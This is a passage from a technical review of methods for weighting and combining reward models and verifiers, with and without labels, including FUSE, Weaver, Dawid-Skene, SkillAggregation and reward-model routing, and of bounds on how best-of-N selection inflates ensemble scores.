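This is equivalent to maximizing the expected number of correct verdicts. For three responses with estimated probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, accepting the first two and rejecting the third gives 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.6. Rejecting the second as well gives 1.2. A response at 0.5 has no influence, so the fit depends mostly on responses whose probabilities, as estimated from the triples, are well away from 0.5.

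### Results on the shared data

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on the Weaver data, which also include responses from a smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The panel for that generator contains only trained reward models and no prompted judges. Weaver and the logistic regression each had labels for all 100 responses to 5% of the questions, or 2,500 labels on MATH500.

| Best-of-100 accuracy | Equal-weight average | FUSE, no labels | Weaver, 5% labels | Logistic regression, 5% labels |
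|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70B generator** | | | | |
| GPQA | 60.1% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| MATH500 | 92.4% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |
| MMLU | 92.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 93.1% |
| MMLU Pro | 87.0% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| **8B generator** | | | | |
| GPQA | 37.8% | 40.5% | 47.1% | 35.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.4% | 42.7% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| MATH500 | 75.2% | 83.9% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
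| MMLU | 81.9% | 84.9% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| MMLU Pro | 67.2% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 65.2% |

These accuracies are for generators from 2024, and Lee and colleagues described the benchmarks as too easy for the models of early 2026, so the useful information is in the differences between columns.

FUSE beat the equal-weight average in all ten settings, by 0.4 to 8.7 points and by 4.1 on average. Weaver's average gain was almost the same, at 4.0 points, and each system beat the other in five settings. FUSE therefore did about as well as Weaver while using no labels. The ten settings are not independent, because GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA and the two panels share many reward models.

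Most of the improvement over choosing a response at random came from equal-weight averaging, which added 15.7 points over the ten settings. FUSE's weights added another 4.1. FUSE still fell far short of always picking a right response when there was one, especially with the smaller generator. On GPQA, that generator wrote at least one right response to 95.2% of the questions, but FUSE picked a right one for only 40.5%.

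With the 70B generator, logistic regression on 5% of the labels beat the plain average on every benchmark, by a mean of 4.8 points. With the 8B generator, it beat the plain average by 12.8 points on MATH500 but trailed it by 1.5 to 4.1 points on each of the other benchmarks. A small labelled sample therefore does not guarantee better weights, even when it contains thousands of responses, because those responses come from few questions.

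On the 8B data, the single verifier with the highest balanced accuracy also beat the average on four of the five benchmarks, though a user would have needed to know which verifier that was. With the 70B generator, the average beat the best single verifier on all five. FUSE beat the best single verifier in nine of the ten settings.

### Harder questions and more recent models

Lee and colleagues also ran two newer tests that used language models as verifiers. The first used 649 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions that leading models had not yet mastered in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 50 responses to each question, and seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored them. The team kept only questions with at least one right response. The second test used 123 modified problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist.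 A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 50 responses to each problem, and nine open-weight models scored them.

| Best-of-50 accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Random response | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Equal-weight average | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Best single verifier | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| Logistic regression, 5% labels | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Weaver, 5% labels | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE, no labels | 54.3% | 63.8% |

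On Humanity's Last Exam, the plain average did slightly worse than picking a response at random, while FUSE did 2.2 points better than random. The evidence for FUSE's 2.9-point lead over the average is moderate. If the two rules differed in outcome on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points.

Missing scores may explain part of the average's poor result. The team recorded a zero for the 8.6% of scores where the verifier refused, ran out of space or failed to respond. If the missing scores were spread evenly, nearly half of all responses would have at least one false zero. An equal-weight average gives these false zeros the same weight as real scores, so an average that skipped the missing scores would have been a better comparison.

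On the olympiad problems, FUSE only matched the average, and every method that used labels did worse than both. The nine verifiers had similar accuracies, mostly just above chance, and their errors were close to independent. Equal weights are nearly ideal under those conditions, as the earlier formula for the loss from wrong weights implies, so there was almost nothing to gain from estimating them. Each of the 123 problems counts for 0.8 points, and the gap between the average and Weaver is about two problems.

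### Plain Dawid-Skene loses to the average

In the appendix to the FUSE paper, Lee and colleagues report results for Dawid and Skene's original annotator-aggregation method, fitted by EM, on the same ten settings. It scored below the equal-weight average in all of them.

| Best-of-100 accuracy | Average, 70B generator | Dawid-Skene, 70B generator | Average, 8B generator | Dawid-Skene, 8B generator |
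|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 60.1% | 54.3% | 37.8% | 31.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 52.4% | 38.4% | 33.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.4% | 81.2% | 75.2% | 55.1% |
| MMLU | 92.4% | 84.8% | 81.9% | 71.8% |
| MMLU Pro | 87.0% | 75.0% | 67.2% | 53.9% |

The average loss was 9.7 points, more than twice FUSE's average gain. Other established methods also did poorly. A method that applies Jaffe and colleagues' formulas and then takes a weighted vote, assuming the verifiers are independent, lost to the equal-weight average in seven of the ten settings. FUSE uses the same formulas in its second step, so the estimated hit rates alone do not explain its success. The version of the Jaffe method that sorts verifiers into dependent groups lost in all ten settings, and on GPQA with the smaller generator it was no better than picking at random.

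The verifiers on this panel clearly violate the independence assumption. With the 70B generator, the panel includes three process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Each appears two or three times, with the suffix "avg", "max" or "min", presumably because each entry summarizes the same step scores differently. Entries from the same model are likely to agree often, and a formula that assumes independence treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy, as the earlier example of two copies showed. An equal-weight average also counts these models more than once, but it does not raise their weights further for agreeing with each other.

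Selecting one response out of 100 may put Dawid-Skene at a further disadvantage. It works on votes, so responses with identical votes tie, and Lee and colleagues scored a tie by the share of tied responses that were right. An average of raw scores can usually still separate such responses. The comparison does not show how much of the loss came from thresholding and how much from shared errors, or which of FUSE's additions did the most to avoid it.

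### Where Dawid-Skene did better

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) found a small advantage for Dawid-Skene when the judges were prompted language models. The judges decided whether a line of dialogue contained made-up information (HaluEval), whether an answer was truthful (TruthfulQA) and which of two responses people preferred (Chatbot Arena). The experiments used up to ten judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters each and, separately, five larger ones.

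| Accuracy | Majority vote | Average probability | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, small judges | 76.16% | 76.28% | 76.78% |
| HaluEval, large judges | 80.81% | 81.10% | 80.86% |
| TruthfulQA, small judges | 67.47% | 68.06% | 67.84% |
| TruthfulQA, large judges | 83.63% | 83.85% | 84.08% |
| Chatbot Arena, small judges | 63.93% | 63.24% | 64.71% |
| Chatbot Arena, large judges | 70.61% | 70.65% | 70.64% |

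Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote in all six rows, by 0.03 to 0.78 points. But in three of them it trailed the average probability, which is the closest equivalent to an equal-weight average of reward-model scores. The two studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to, since Dawid-Skene roughly ties with the average in one and clearly loses to it in the other.

Several conditions in Sun and colleagues' experiments favoured Dawid-Skene. They first used a small labelled sample to remove judges that performed near or below chance, so the method ran only on the remaining small judges, eight for TruthfulQA and nine for Chatbot Arena. They also fixed the share of positive items at 50%, which was close to the true figures of 50% for HaluEval and 44% for TruthfulQA. In the Weaver data, by contrast, the share of correct responses ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the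 question.

The tasks also required one verdict per item, and a verdict is still correct if the estimated probability is wrong but on the correct side of 50%. Choosing the best of 100 responses requires comparing all their probabilities, so an error at the top of the ranking can lead to the wrong choice. The prompted judges also answered yes or no, which gave them a natural threshold that a reward model's scores lack.

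Part of the largest gain came from correcting order bias, which cannot affect a reward model that scores each response separately. Some small judges on Chatbot Arena tended to choose whichever response came first, and Dawid-Skene can correct for this because it estimates separate hit rates for the two verdicts. When Sun and colleagues removed the bias by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, Dawid-Skene's advantage over the majority vote with small judges shrank from 0.78 points to 0.14, and the average probability overtook Dawid-Skene.

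### When even good weights add little

Weights cannot help much if the verifiers are about equally good or make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this by weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy on labelled examples and scoring the result on separate examples. The weighted vote beat the majority vote by 0.2 points on one data set and matched it on the other three, including RewardBench. Even perfect estimates of those accuracies, made without labels, could not have done better with the same weighting rule.

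*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found a much larger benefit with nine language models that answered questions themselves. Each model contributed its distribution of answers over several samples. Log-odds weights estimated without labels scored 76.9%, which was 5.5 points above an equal-weight pool, while the best single model scored 75.0%. Weights fitted with labels did no better.

That result supports the theory behind estimated weights, but it may not carry over to reward models. Wrong answers to an open question can differ from one another, so agreement is fairly good evidence that an answer is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence with yes-or-no votes, because two wrong votes always match.

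### The audit of five reward models

In Afrin and Shihab's August 2026 audit, CARE did almost as well as the equal-weight average, choosing correctly on 11 of the 120 mathematics problems compared with the average's 12. The best single model, which the team had identified on a separate set of problems, chose correctly on only nine.

No rule's choices were reliably more or less accurate than those of the plain average. CARE's estimated difference from the average was −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to +3.3). For weights fitted to the reward models' error covariances, the difference was +0.8 points (−1.7 to +4.2). Fitting those weights required correct answers for another 120 problems, so CARE was the only rule tested that estimated weights without labels.

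The benefit of using an ensemble was a little clearer. Five models together chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The test could easily have missed a useful difference between rules, because the weak generator produced a correct answer to only 44 of the 120 problems, and every rule had to fail on the other 76. The widths of the intervals imply that CARE differed in outcome from the average on only about seven problems, and that the covariance weights did so on about three.

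The audit also covered only one task and did not include FUSE or Weaver. Weighting had much less room to help with the audit's five reward models than with a panel of 33 models of widely varying quality. Both intervals include zero gain as well as a gain of about three points, which is similar to Weaver's corrected lead over the full average.

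## Whether reliability can be estimated input by input

If each reward model has a single weight, a model that is reliable on algebra but not on contract law gets the same weight on both. The weight can instead vary with the input, but reliability must then be estimated from fewer responses, in the extreme case just one.

### Why one response is not enough

Suppose four of five reward models approve a response and the fifth rejects it. Either the response is right and the four are correct, or it is wrong and only the fifth is. The votes fit both explanations, and scoring the response again wouldn't help, because deterministic models would vote the same way. A deterministic model's reliability on a single response is either 100% or zero, and anyone who knew which could tell from its vote whether the response is right.

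More labels per item can help under some conditions. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) proves that, with $C$ categories, identifiability requires at least $2C-1$ noisy labels per item, which means three for a yes-or-no question. But the proof uses a multinomial model, which treats an item's labels as independent draws from one distribution. Three scores from the same reward model are copies of one draw, so they don't meet this assumption. Three different reward models would meet it only if they had the same error rates, but the user is trying to measure how those rates differ.

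A reward model's reliability on a single input therefore has to mean its accuracy over a group of similar inputs. A broader group provides more evidence, but it is also more likely to include inputs on which the model behaves differently.

### Pooling everything

The widest group is the whole collection, which is what the three-verifier formula uses. Let $a_i(x)$ be model $i$'s edge on inputs of type $x$, and suppose the models err independently within each type. With right and wrong answers equally common, the average product of two models' votes is

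$$E[v_iv_j]=E[a_i(x)\,a_j(x)]=\bar a_i\,\bar a_j+\mathrm{Cov}\big(a_i(x),a_j(x)\big)$$

The formula includes only the product of the average edges, so the covariance introduces an error whenever the models' accuracies rise and fall together across inputs.

Suppose several unrelated models are each 95% accurate on easy items and 55% accurate on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Their true accuracy is 75%. Their edges are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average product is $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$, from which the formula gives an edge of 0.64 and an accuracy of 82%. This overestimate also inflates confidence. When three of these models agree, Bayes' rule with the estimated accuracies gives a 99% chance that they are right, but unanimous verdicts are right 92% of the time overall and only 65% on hard items.

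If the models have different specialities, the covariance can be negative. Suppose half the items are algebra and half are law.

| Model | Accuracy on algebra | Accuracy on law | True overall accuracy | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| B | 55% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 92% |

On every item, one of the two specialists is nearly guessing, so they agree little more often than they would by chance. Model C agrees moderately with both, so the formula wrongly rates it the most reliable, even though the models share no bias.

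Whitehill and colleagues' GLAD (2009) handles difficulty by giving each item its own parameter. The probability that model $k$ votes correctly on item $n$ is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\alpha_k\beta_n)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the model's ability, and $\beta_n$ is always positive, large for easy items and near zero for very hard ones. A model with ability 1 is 95% accurate when $\beta_n$ is 2.94 and 55% accurate when it is 0.20. Doubling the ability raises these accuracies to 99.7% and 60%. GLAD uses EM to estimate both sets of parameters and the true labels together.

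With balanced classes, the log-odds that an item is right are

$$\beta_n\sum_k\alpha_kv_k$$

In GLAD, an item's difficulty multiplies every model's weight by the same factor, so it can change the confidence in the verdict but not the verdict itself, except indirectly by improving the estimates of ability. GLAD also can't represent specialists, because a model with higher ability is more accurate on every item.

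The difficulty estimates are fragile in a small ensemble. Each new item adds an unknown $\beta_n$, and the only direct evidence about it is one vote per model. If all five models agree, the fit keeps improving as $\beta_n$ grows, so without a prior the item is estimated to be infinitely easy. An item that every model gets wrong would therefore look like the easiest in the collection. In their 2024 review, Ibrahim and colleagues list GLAD among the methods with no guarantee of identifiability.

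### Topics and bands of difficulty

If the user knows each item's topic, the simplest remedy is to apply the three-verifier formula within each topic. On algebra alone, the average products in the example above are 0.09 for A and B, 0.45 for A and C, and 0.05 for B and C. The formula gives A a squared edge of $0.09\times0.45/0.05=0.81$, and therefore an edge of 0.9, which corresponds to its correct accuracy of 95%.

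Splitting the data makes the accuracy estimates less precise, especially where the models are weakest. The table shows how many items it takes to reduce the standard error of one model's estimated accuracy to one percentage point, assuming three equally accurate, independent models and using the standard approximation.

| | Unlabelled items | Labelled items |
|---|---|---|
| Models 95% accurate | about 560 | about 480 |
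| Models 55% accurate | about 190,000 | about 2,500 |

Agreement between models is almost as informative as labels on easy items. On hard items, two models agree only 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and one label is about as informative as 75 unlabelled items. If all the reward models do poorly on a topic, a user who wants to know which to trust will usually do better to get labels for that topic than to rely on agreement.

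When the user doesn't know which items are hard, they must also estimate difficulty from the votes. Suppose comparisons are in random order, items fall into two bands of difficulty, and each model has one accuracy per band. With five models, there are 11 unknowns, including the share of hard items, and the votes provide 15 independent numbers. With four models, there are nine unknowns but only seven numbers. A small ensemble can therefore support few, if any, bands beyond two, and even with five models, having enough numbers doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

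### Many responses to one prompt

Another way to pool is to group the 50 or 100 responses that best-of-N selection produces for the same prompt, since the topic and much of the difficulty stay constant within the group.

This is also the comparison that matters for selection, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide to it. Suppose 90% of responses are right on the easy half of the prompts and 10% are right on the hard half. One reward model approves every response to an easy prompt and rejects every response to a hard one. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but it can't help choose among responses to the same prompt, so the chosen response is right 50% of the time, the same as with a random choice. A second model has a sensitivity and specificity of 75% on every prompt. If a response it approves is chosen for each prompt, the choice is right about 96% of the time on easy prompts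 and 25% on hard ones, or 61% on average. Lee and colleagues note more generally that a verifier's balanced accuracy doesn't determine how well it selects.

Agreement pooled over prompts has the same defect. Two models that both detect hard prompts will often agree, and the formula counts this as agreement about which responses are right.

Using only the responses to one prompt removes that error but leaves little data. With 100 responses and three independent models that are each 80% accurate, the standard error of an estimated accuracy is about six points, even when half the responses are right. If only five are right, the estimated sensitivity of a model that approves 80% of right responses has a standard error of 18 points, even with every response labeled. A larger panel provides more pairs and triples of models to average over, but the number of right responses stays the same.

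The sign problem also becomes harder, because most verifiers now have to beat chance on that particular prompt. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. It may fail on a prompt with one tempting wrong answer. If most verifiers score that answer above the right one, the estimates will treat the minority that score the right one higher as worse than chance.

FUSE, the label-free method from Lee and colleagues, can fit a separate rule for each prompt or, in its batched mode, stack the scores for all prompts into one table and fit a single rule. To test FUSE on varied tasks, they combined the first 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks used for Weaver. They gave Weaver the labels for 25 held-out questions, which came equally from all five benchmarks in one version of the test and entirely from GPQA in the other.

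| Best-of-100 accuracy | Random response | Equal-weight average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from all benchmarks, 8B generator | 40.2% | 63.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Labels from all benchmarks, 70B generator | 64.0% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 81.8% |
| Labels from GPQA, 8B generator | 41.1% | 64.2% | 58.4% | 65.2% |
| Labels from GPQA, 70B generator | 65.3% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 82.4% |

FUSE beat the equal-weight average by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues attribute its performance on mixed tasks to working prompt by prompt, but the comparison doesn't isolate this, because FUSE also differs from the average in its thresholds, estimated hit rates and final regression. Running FUSE both prompt by prompt and in batches on the same questions would show whether they are right, but the table has no result for batched FUSE.

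The equal-weight average also adapts to each prompt, but more crudely. Lee and colleagues rescale each verifier's scores so that its lowest score for a prompt becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1. This removes differences in scale between prompts, but it also gives a verifier whose original scores barely differ as much influence as one whose scores differ widely.

The comparison with Weaver is ambiguous. Taking the labels only from GPQA widened FUSE's lead from 4.3 to 6.8 points with the 8B generator, as expected if a pooled rule transferred badly between tasks, but narrowed it from 3.5 to 2.8 points with the 70B generator. Only 475 questions remain in each version. If two methods got different results on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so none of FUSE's leads over the average is secure on its own.

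### Networks that read the input

A neural network can pool inputs without fixed topics, by learning which ones resemble each other. Crowdlayer, which Rodrigues and Pereira introduced in 2018 for image labelling, trains a network to predict the truth from the item itself. For a response $x$, call the network's estimated probability of correctness $s(x)$. Each verifier has a sensitivity $\psi_k$ and a specificity $\eta_k$, and the predicted chance that it approves is

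$$P(k\text{ approves}\mid x)=\psi_k\,s(x)+(1-\eta_k)\big(1-s(x)\big)$$

Crowdlayer trains the network and the verifiers' hit rates together to make the predicted votes match the actual votes as closely as possible. The user then keeps the network and discards the hit rates. Crowdlayer's estimate of the truth depends on the input, but it assigns each verifier the same reliability on every input.

Sun and colleagues' SkillAggregation makes two changes. It uses the votes when it judges a response, combining them with $s(x)$ by Bayes' rule. Suppose the network gives a response a 70% chance of being right, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. If the judge approves, the probability rises to 84%, and if it rejects, the probability falls to 28%. SkillAggregation also adds a penalty to the training loss to stop overconfident judges from dominating:

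$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_k(\psi_k+\eta_k-1)^2$$

In a variant called SkillAggregation-X, the hit rates depend on the input. A linear layer computes $\psi_k(x)$ and $\eta_k(x)$ from the network's internal summary of the text. Sun and colleagues tested both versions with the judges described earlier, using GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model, as the network.

| Accuracy | Average probability | Crowdlayer | SkillAggregation, fixed hit rates | SkillAggregation-X |
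|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, small judges | 76.28% | 79.27% | 80.83% | 81.06% |
| HaluEval, large judges | 81.10% | 83.94% | 84.88% | 84.79% |
| TruthfulQA, small judges | 68.06% | 67.74% | 68.74% | 68.77% |
| TruthfulQA, large judges | 83.85% | 83.87% | 84.45% | 84.57% |
| Chatbot Arena, small judges | 63.24% | 64.06% | 64.22% | 64.43% |
| Chatbot Arena, large judges | 70.65% | 70.38% | 70.66% | 70.72% |

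SkillAggregation-X beats the average in every row, by almost five points on HaluEval with small judges. Hardly any of this gain comes from input-dependent reliability, since letting the hit rates vary changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.2 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. The larger gains came from the network's own assessment of the text, which in effect makes it one more verifier. On HaluEval, training GPT-2 to imitate the majority vote of the small judges gave 78.78%, 2.6 points better than the majority vote itself. On Chatbot Arena, where GPT-2 predicts human preferences poorly, Dawid and Skene's method did better than both versions when the judges were small.

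The method isn't entirely label-free, because Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled examples per task to choose the training checkpoint and settings such as $\lambda$. It also needs a fairly large collection of items. With 1,000, the results were noisy and didn't always beat a majority vote.

### When the votes determine the answer

The 250 labels may matter more than one would expect from so few, because SkillAggregation-X's training loss doesn't have a unique best solution. Suppose a judge approves 75% of responses of some type. Setting $\psi_k(x)=0.75$ and $\eta_k(x)=0.25$ fits this rate, and means that the judge approves right and wrong responses equally often. Doing the same for every judge and type of response fits all the approval rates perfectly and makes the penalty zero, whatever the value of $s(x)$. Training may never reach this solution, but the loss doesn't discourage it. Using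 labels to choose a checkpoint helps avoid it.

Fixed hit rates reduce the ambiguity, since the same $\psi_k$ and $\eta_k$ must then fit a judge's votes on every type of response, but some ambiguity remains. If $s(x)$ ranges from 0 to 1 and every judge has hit rates of 0.8, approval rates range from 20% to 80%. The votes would look the same if every judge were perfect and $s(x)$ ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8.

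Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, give conditions that rule out such alternatives when hit rates are constant. Their main theorem requires, at least approximately, that some items be anchor points, whose true category is certain from the item itself, and that each category have a specialist who gives its label to every item in the category and to no others. With only two categories, such a specialist is an almost perfect verifier.

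Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu's results for unlimited data require weaker assumptions. For yes-or-no votes, the verifiers need only include the two specialists described earlier, one that never approves a wrong response and another that never rejects a right one. They also propose adding a loss term that favours widely spread predictions. With this term, the specialists are unnecessary if the items are varied enough and at least one verifier's votes carry information.

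These proofs only partly avoid the main objection to applying such methods to reward models. They don't require the annotators to err independently, but they assume constant hit rates, which excludes many of the same errors. If every reward model overrates long answers, each one's chance of approving a wrong response depends on the response's length, and a single specificity can't describe it. The theory also assumes that the network can nearly predict the truth from the text, but for difficult mathematics, a network that could do this would already be an excellent verifier.

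Experiments support roughly what the theory claims. The table compares networks trained on three datasets. People labeled photographs by category (LabelMe) and music by genre, and five deliberately weak classifiers labeled handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Test accuracy | LabelMe, 59 people | Music, 44 people | MNIST, 5 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on majority votes | 79.57% | 63.40% | 83.10% |
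| Network trained on Dawid-Skene labels | 78.26% | 64.66% | 69.09% |
| Crowdlayer | 81.41% | 65.53% | 53.12% |
| Added term for spread-out predictions | 85.85% | 67.13% | 87.21% |

Crowdlayer gained about two points with large crowds but lost 30 points with five weak classifiers, which were unlikely to include specialists. The added term fixed this. Small ensembles of reward models could have the same problem, though each classifier labelled only 10% of the digits, whereas reward models can score every response.

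Few proofs cover hit rates that depend on the input. In a 2024 review, Ibrahim and colleagues call it "fundamentally challenging" to identify both the truth and the input-dependent errors from votes that mix the two. They describe one partial solution, COINNet, which assumes that confusion matrices are constant except on occasional outliers. Two or more annotators are then enough to identify the true-label predictor. COINNet beat the best method that uses constant confusion matrices by 2.0, 0.4 and 12.6 points on three image collections. A reward model that fails on all of contract law doesn't fit COINNet's assumption unless legal prompts are rare.

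Estimates of one annotator's errors can also draw on other annotators' labels. In *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) first train one network on everyone's labels to predict how errors depend on the item. They then adjust its last layer for each annotator, and finally share information between annotators whose adjusted layers are similar. This helps when each person labels only a few items.

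Reward models don't have that shortage, and the method's first step is risky for them. It infers the true category for a subset of items whose noisy labels strongly favor one answer, then learns the error rates from those items. If the models in an ensemble share a mistake, the items they get wrong most confidently could enter this subset as correct examples. Li and colleagues' theorems bound how well the learned error rates generalize from the inferred labels to new items, but they don't show that votes alone determine those rates.

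### Routers that learn from labels or training feedback

Another approach, called routing, uses outside evidence to pick one reward model for each input. It takes less compute than running the whole ensemble because only the chosen model scores the responses. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) compares two routers, LASER and the paper's own BayesianRouter. Both work during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of its own responses after a reward model has chosen the better response in each pair.

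LASER, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the choice of reward model as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns which option works best by trying them. It picks one reward model for each batch of prompts and adjusts later picks based on the effect on training. Wu and Lu found that LASER's selection algorithm often settled on a single model after a few batches.

To build BayesianRouter, Wu and Lu first ran four small reward models on 50,402 human-labelled preference pairs and recorded which models chose the correct response. They then trained a network to represent each pair as a vector $\mathbf h$ and each reward model as a vector $\mathbf w_k$, so that $\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf w_k$ is highest for the models most likely to be right. During DPO, the router keeps a probability distribution over each $\mathbf w_k$. For every new pair, it draws a value of each $\mathbf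 w_k$ at random from its distribution and uses the reward model with the highest $\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf w_k$, so it continues to try models it is unsure about.

The router then updates the distribution for the model it chose, using the negative of the DPO loss as feedback. This loss is low when the language model has already moved towards the response that the reward model prefers. It therefore measures how well the reward model agrees with the direction of training, which may be wrong. While the language model is still identical to its starting copy, the loss is 0.693 whichever response the reward model prefers, so the feedback provides no information about the router's choice.

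| Result after training | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reward model alone | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.22 | 57.03 |
| Majority vote of four | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| LASER | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter, feedback only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter, labels only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
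| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

The first three columns give scores against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the last two give accuracy. BayesianRouter did best on all five benchmarks. LASER trailed the majority vote on all five, though these figures come from a competitor's rerun. Without labels, BayesianRouter roughly tied with the majority vote. It calls one reward model instead of four, which is useful if scoring takes a lot of compute, but the tie isn't evidence that training feedback reveals which model to trust.

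Wu and Lu also measured how often the chosen reward model was right. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four models judged correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. On new pairs from one of the datasets used for training, the router trained on labels reached 90.3%, compared with 83.2% for the majority vote and 81.4% for the best single model. On 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, which was not used in training, it reached 87.9%, compared with 87.7% for the best single model, a difference of about eight pairs. In a simulated training run on these pairs, feedback raised the router's accuracy only to 88.2%, and a router with feedback but no labels reached 85.7%.

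Coarser groups might have worked better on the unfamiliar pairs. RewardBench 2 divides them into five subjects, and different reward models lead on different subjects. The fourth model leads on mathematics, where it is right on 90.1% of pairs, and the second leads on factual questions. Using the best model for each subject would have given about 89.6% accuracy overall, 1.6 points above the router trained on labels. That figure is slightly optimistic because the same pairs were used to choose the models and to score them. The bias should be small, since there are only five choices, each based on between 282 and 1,000 pairs.

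## Whether reliability estimates hold up when responses are optimized against the ensemble

A reliability estimate describes how a reward model behaves on a particular collection of responses. That is enough for a user who only wants to grade that collection, but developers usually also search for high-scoring responses or train a language model to write them. Both favour responses that the ensemble overrates, so the resulting responses are not typical of those used to measure reliability.

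Because averaging shrinks individual errors but not shared ones, the shared errors are the most rewarding to exploit, and agreement cannot reveal them.

### How much selection can inflate a score

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the damage in the simple case of best-of-N selection from a fixed language model. Let $z_n$ be the ensemble's averaged error on response $n$, after removing any offset common to all responses to the prompt. The selected response's score overstates its quality by that response's error, which is at most $\max_n z_n$.

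Assume that the errors average zero and that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. In symbols, $E[e^{\lambda z_n}]\le e^{\lambda^2v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. Then for any positive $\lambda$,

$$\lambda\,E[\max_n z_n]\;\le\;\log E\big[e^{\lambda\max_n z_n}\big]\;\le\;\log\sum_{n=1}^{N}E\big[e^{\lambda z_n}\big]\;\le\;\log N+\frac{\lambda^2v}{2}$$

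The first inequality is Jensen's, which here says that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The next holds because the largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum, and the last applies the assumption. Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log N/v}$, which makes the right side as small as possible, gives

$$E[\max_n z_n]\le\sqrt{2v\log N}$$

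The responses don't have to be independent. By a similar argument, the winner's expected quality is at most twice this amount below that of the best response in the sample.

Suppose N is 32 and each reward model's error has variance 1. For the last two columns of the table, we also assume that quality has variance 1, and that quality and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other and across responses.

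| Ensemble | $v$ | Limit on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four models, independent errors | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Four models, error correlation 0.65 | 0.74 | 2.26 | 1.16 | 1.57 |

A perfect ensemble would gain 2.07. Four independent models come fairly close, while four correlated ones do only a little better than one. Adding more models with the same correlation could not lower the limit below 2.12, because $v$ never falls below 0.65. Searching more responses raises the limit slowly, and doubling it takes about a million responses instead of 32.

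The limit is loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and N, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its own limit. In their audit of five reward models on real scores, the full ensemble overstated its chosen answers by 0.107 less than single models did on average (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). This benefit is clearer than the small improvement in accuracy.

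Training can do more harm than best-of-N selection because the language model changes in response to the scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to adaptive searches, provided that their assumption about errors still holds for each new response given everything the search has seen so far. The assumption requires each new response to have an expected error of zero. But if the ensemble overrates lists, a language model that has learned to write lists will produce responses with a positive expected error. Afrin and Shihab therefore say that their result does not cover training in which the assumption fails.

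### Early tests of ensemble disagreement

The first careful test of an ensemble of language reward models did not involve optimizing responses against it. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) asked whether the members disagree most where the ensemble is most wrong. If they do, a user could collect labels for the responses with the most disagreement, or steer the search away from them.

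All ensemble members started from the same pretrained language model, but they differed in the random starting values of their final layer and in which half of the data they were trained on. The data were human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. A reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons selected for labeling using the members' disagreement was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

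To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared disagreement with error on each pair of responses. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The average prediction was well calibrated overall, which means that an ensemble's predictions can give roughly the right overall error rate even when its disagreement is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

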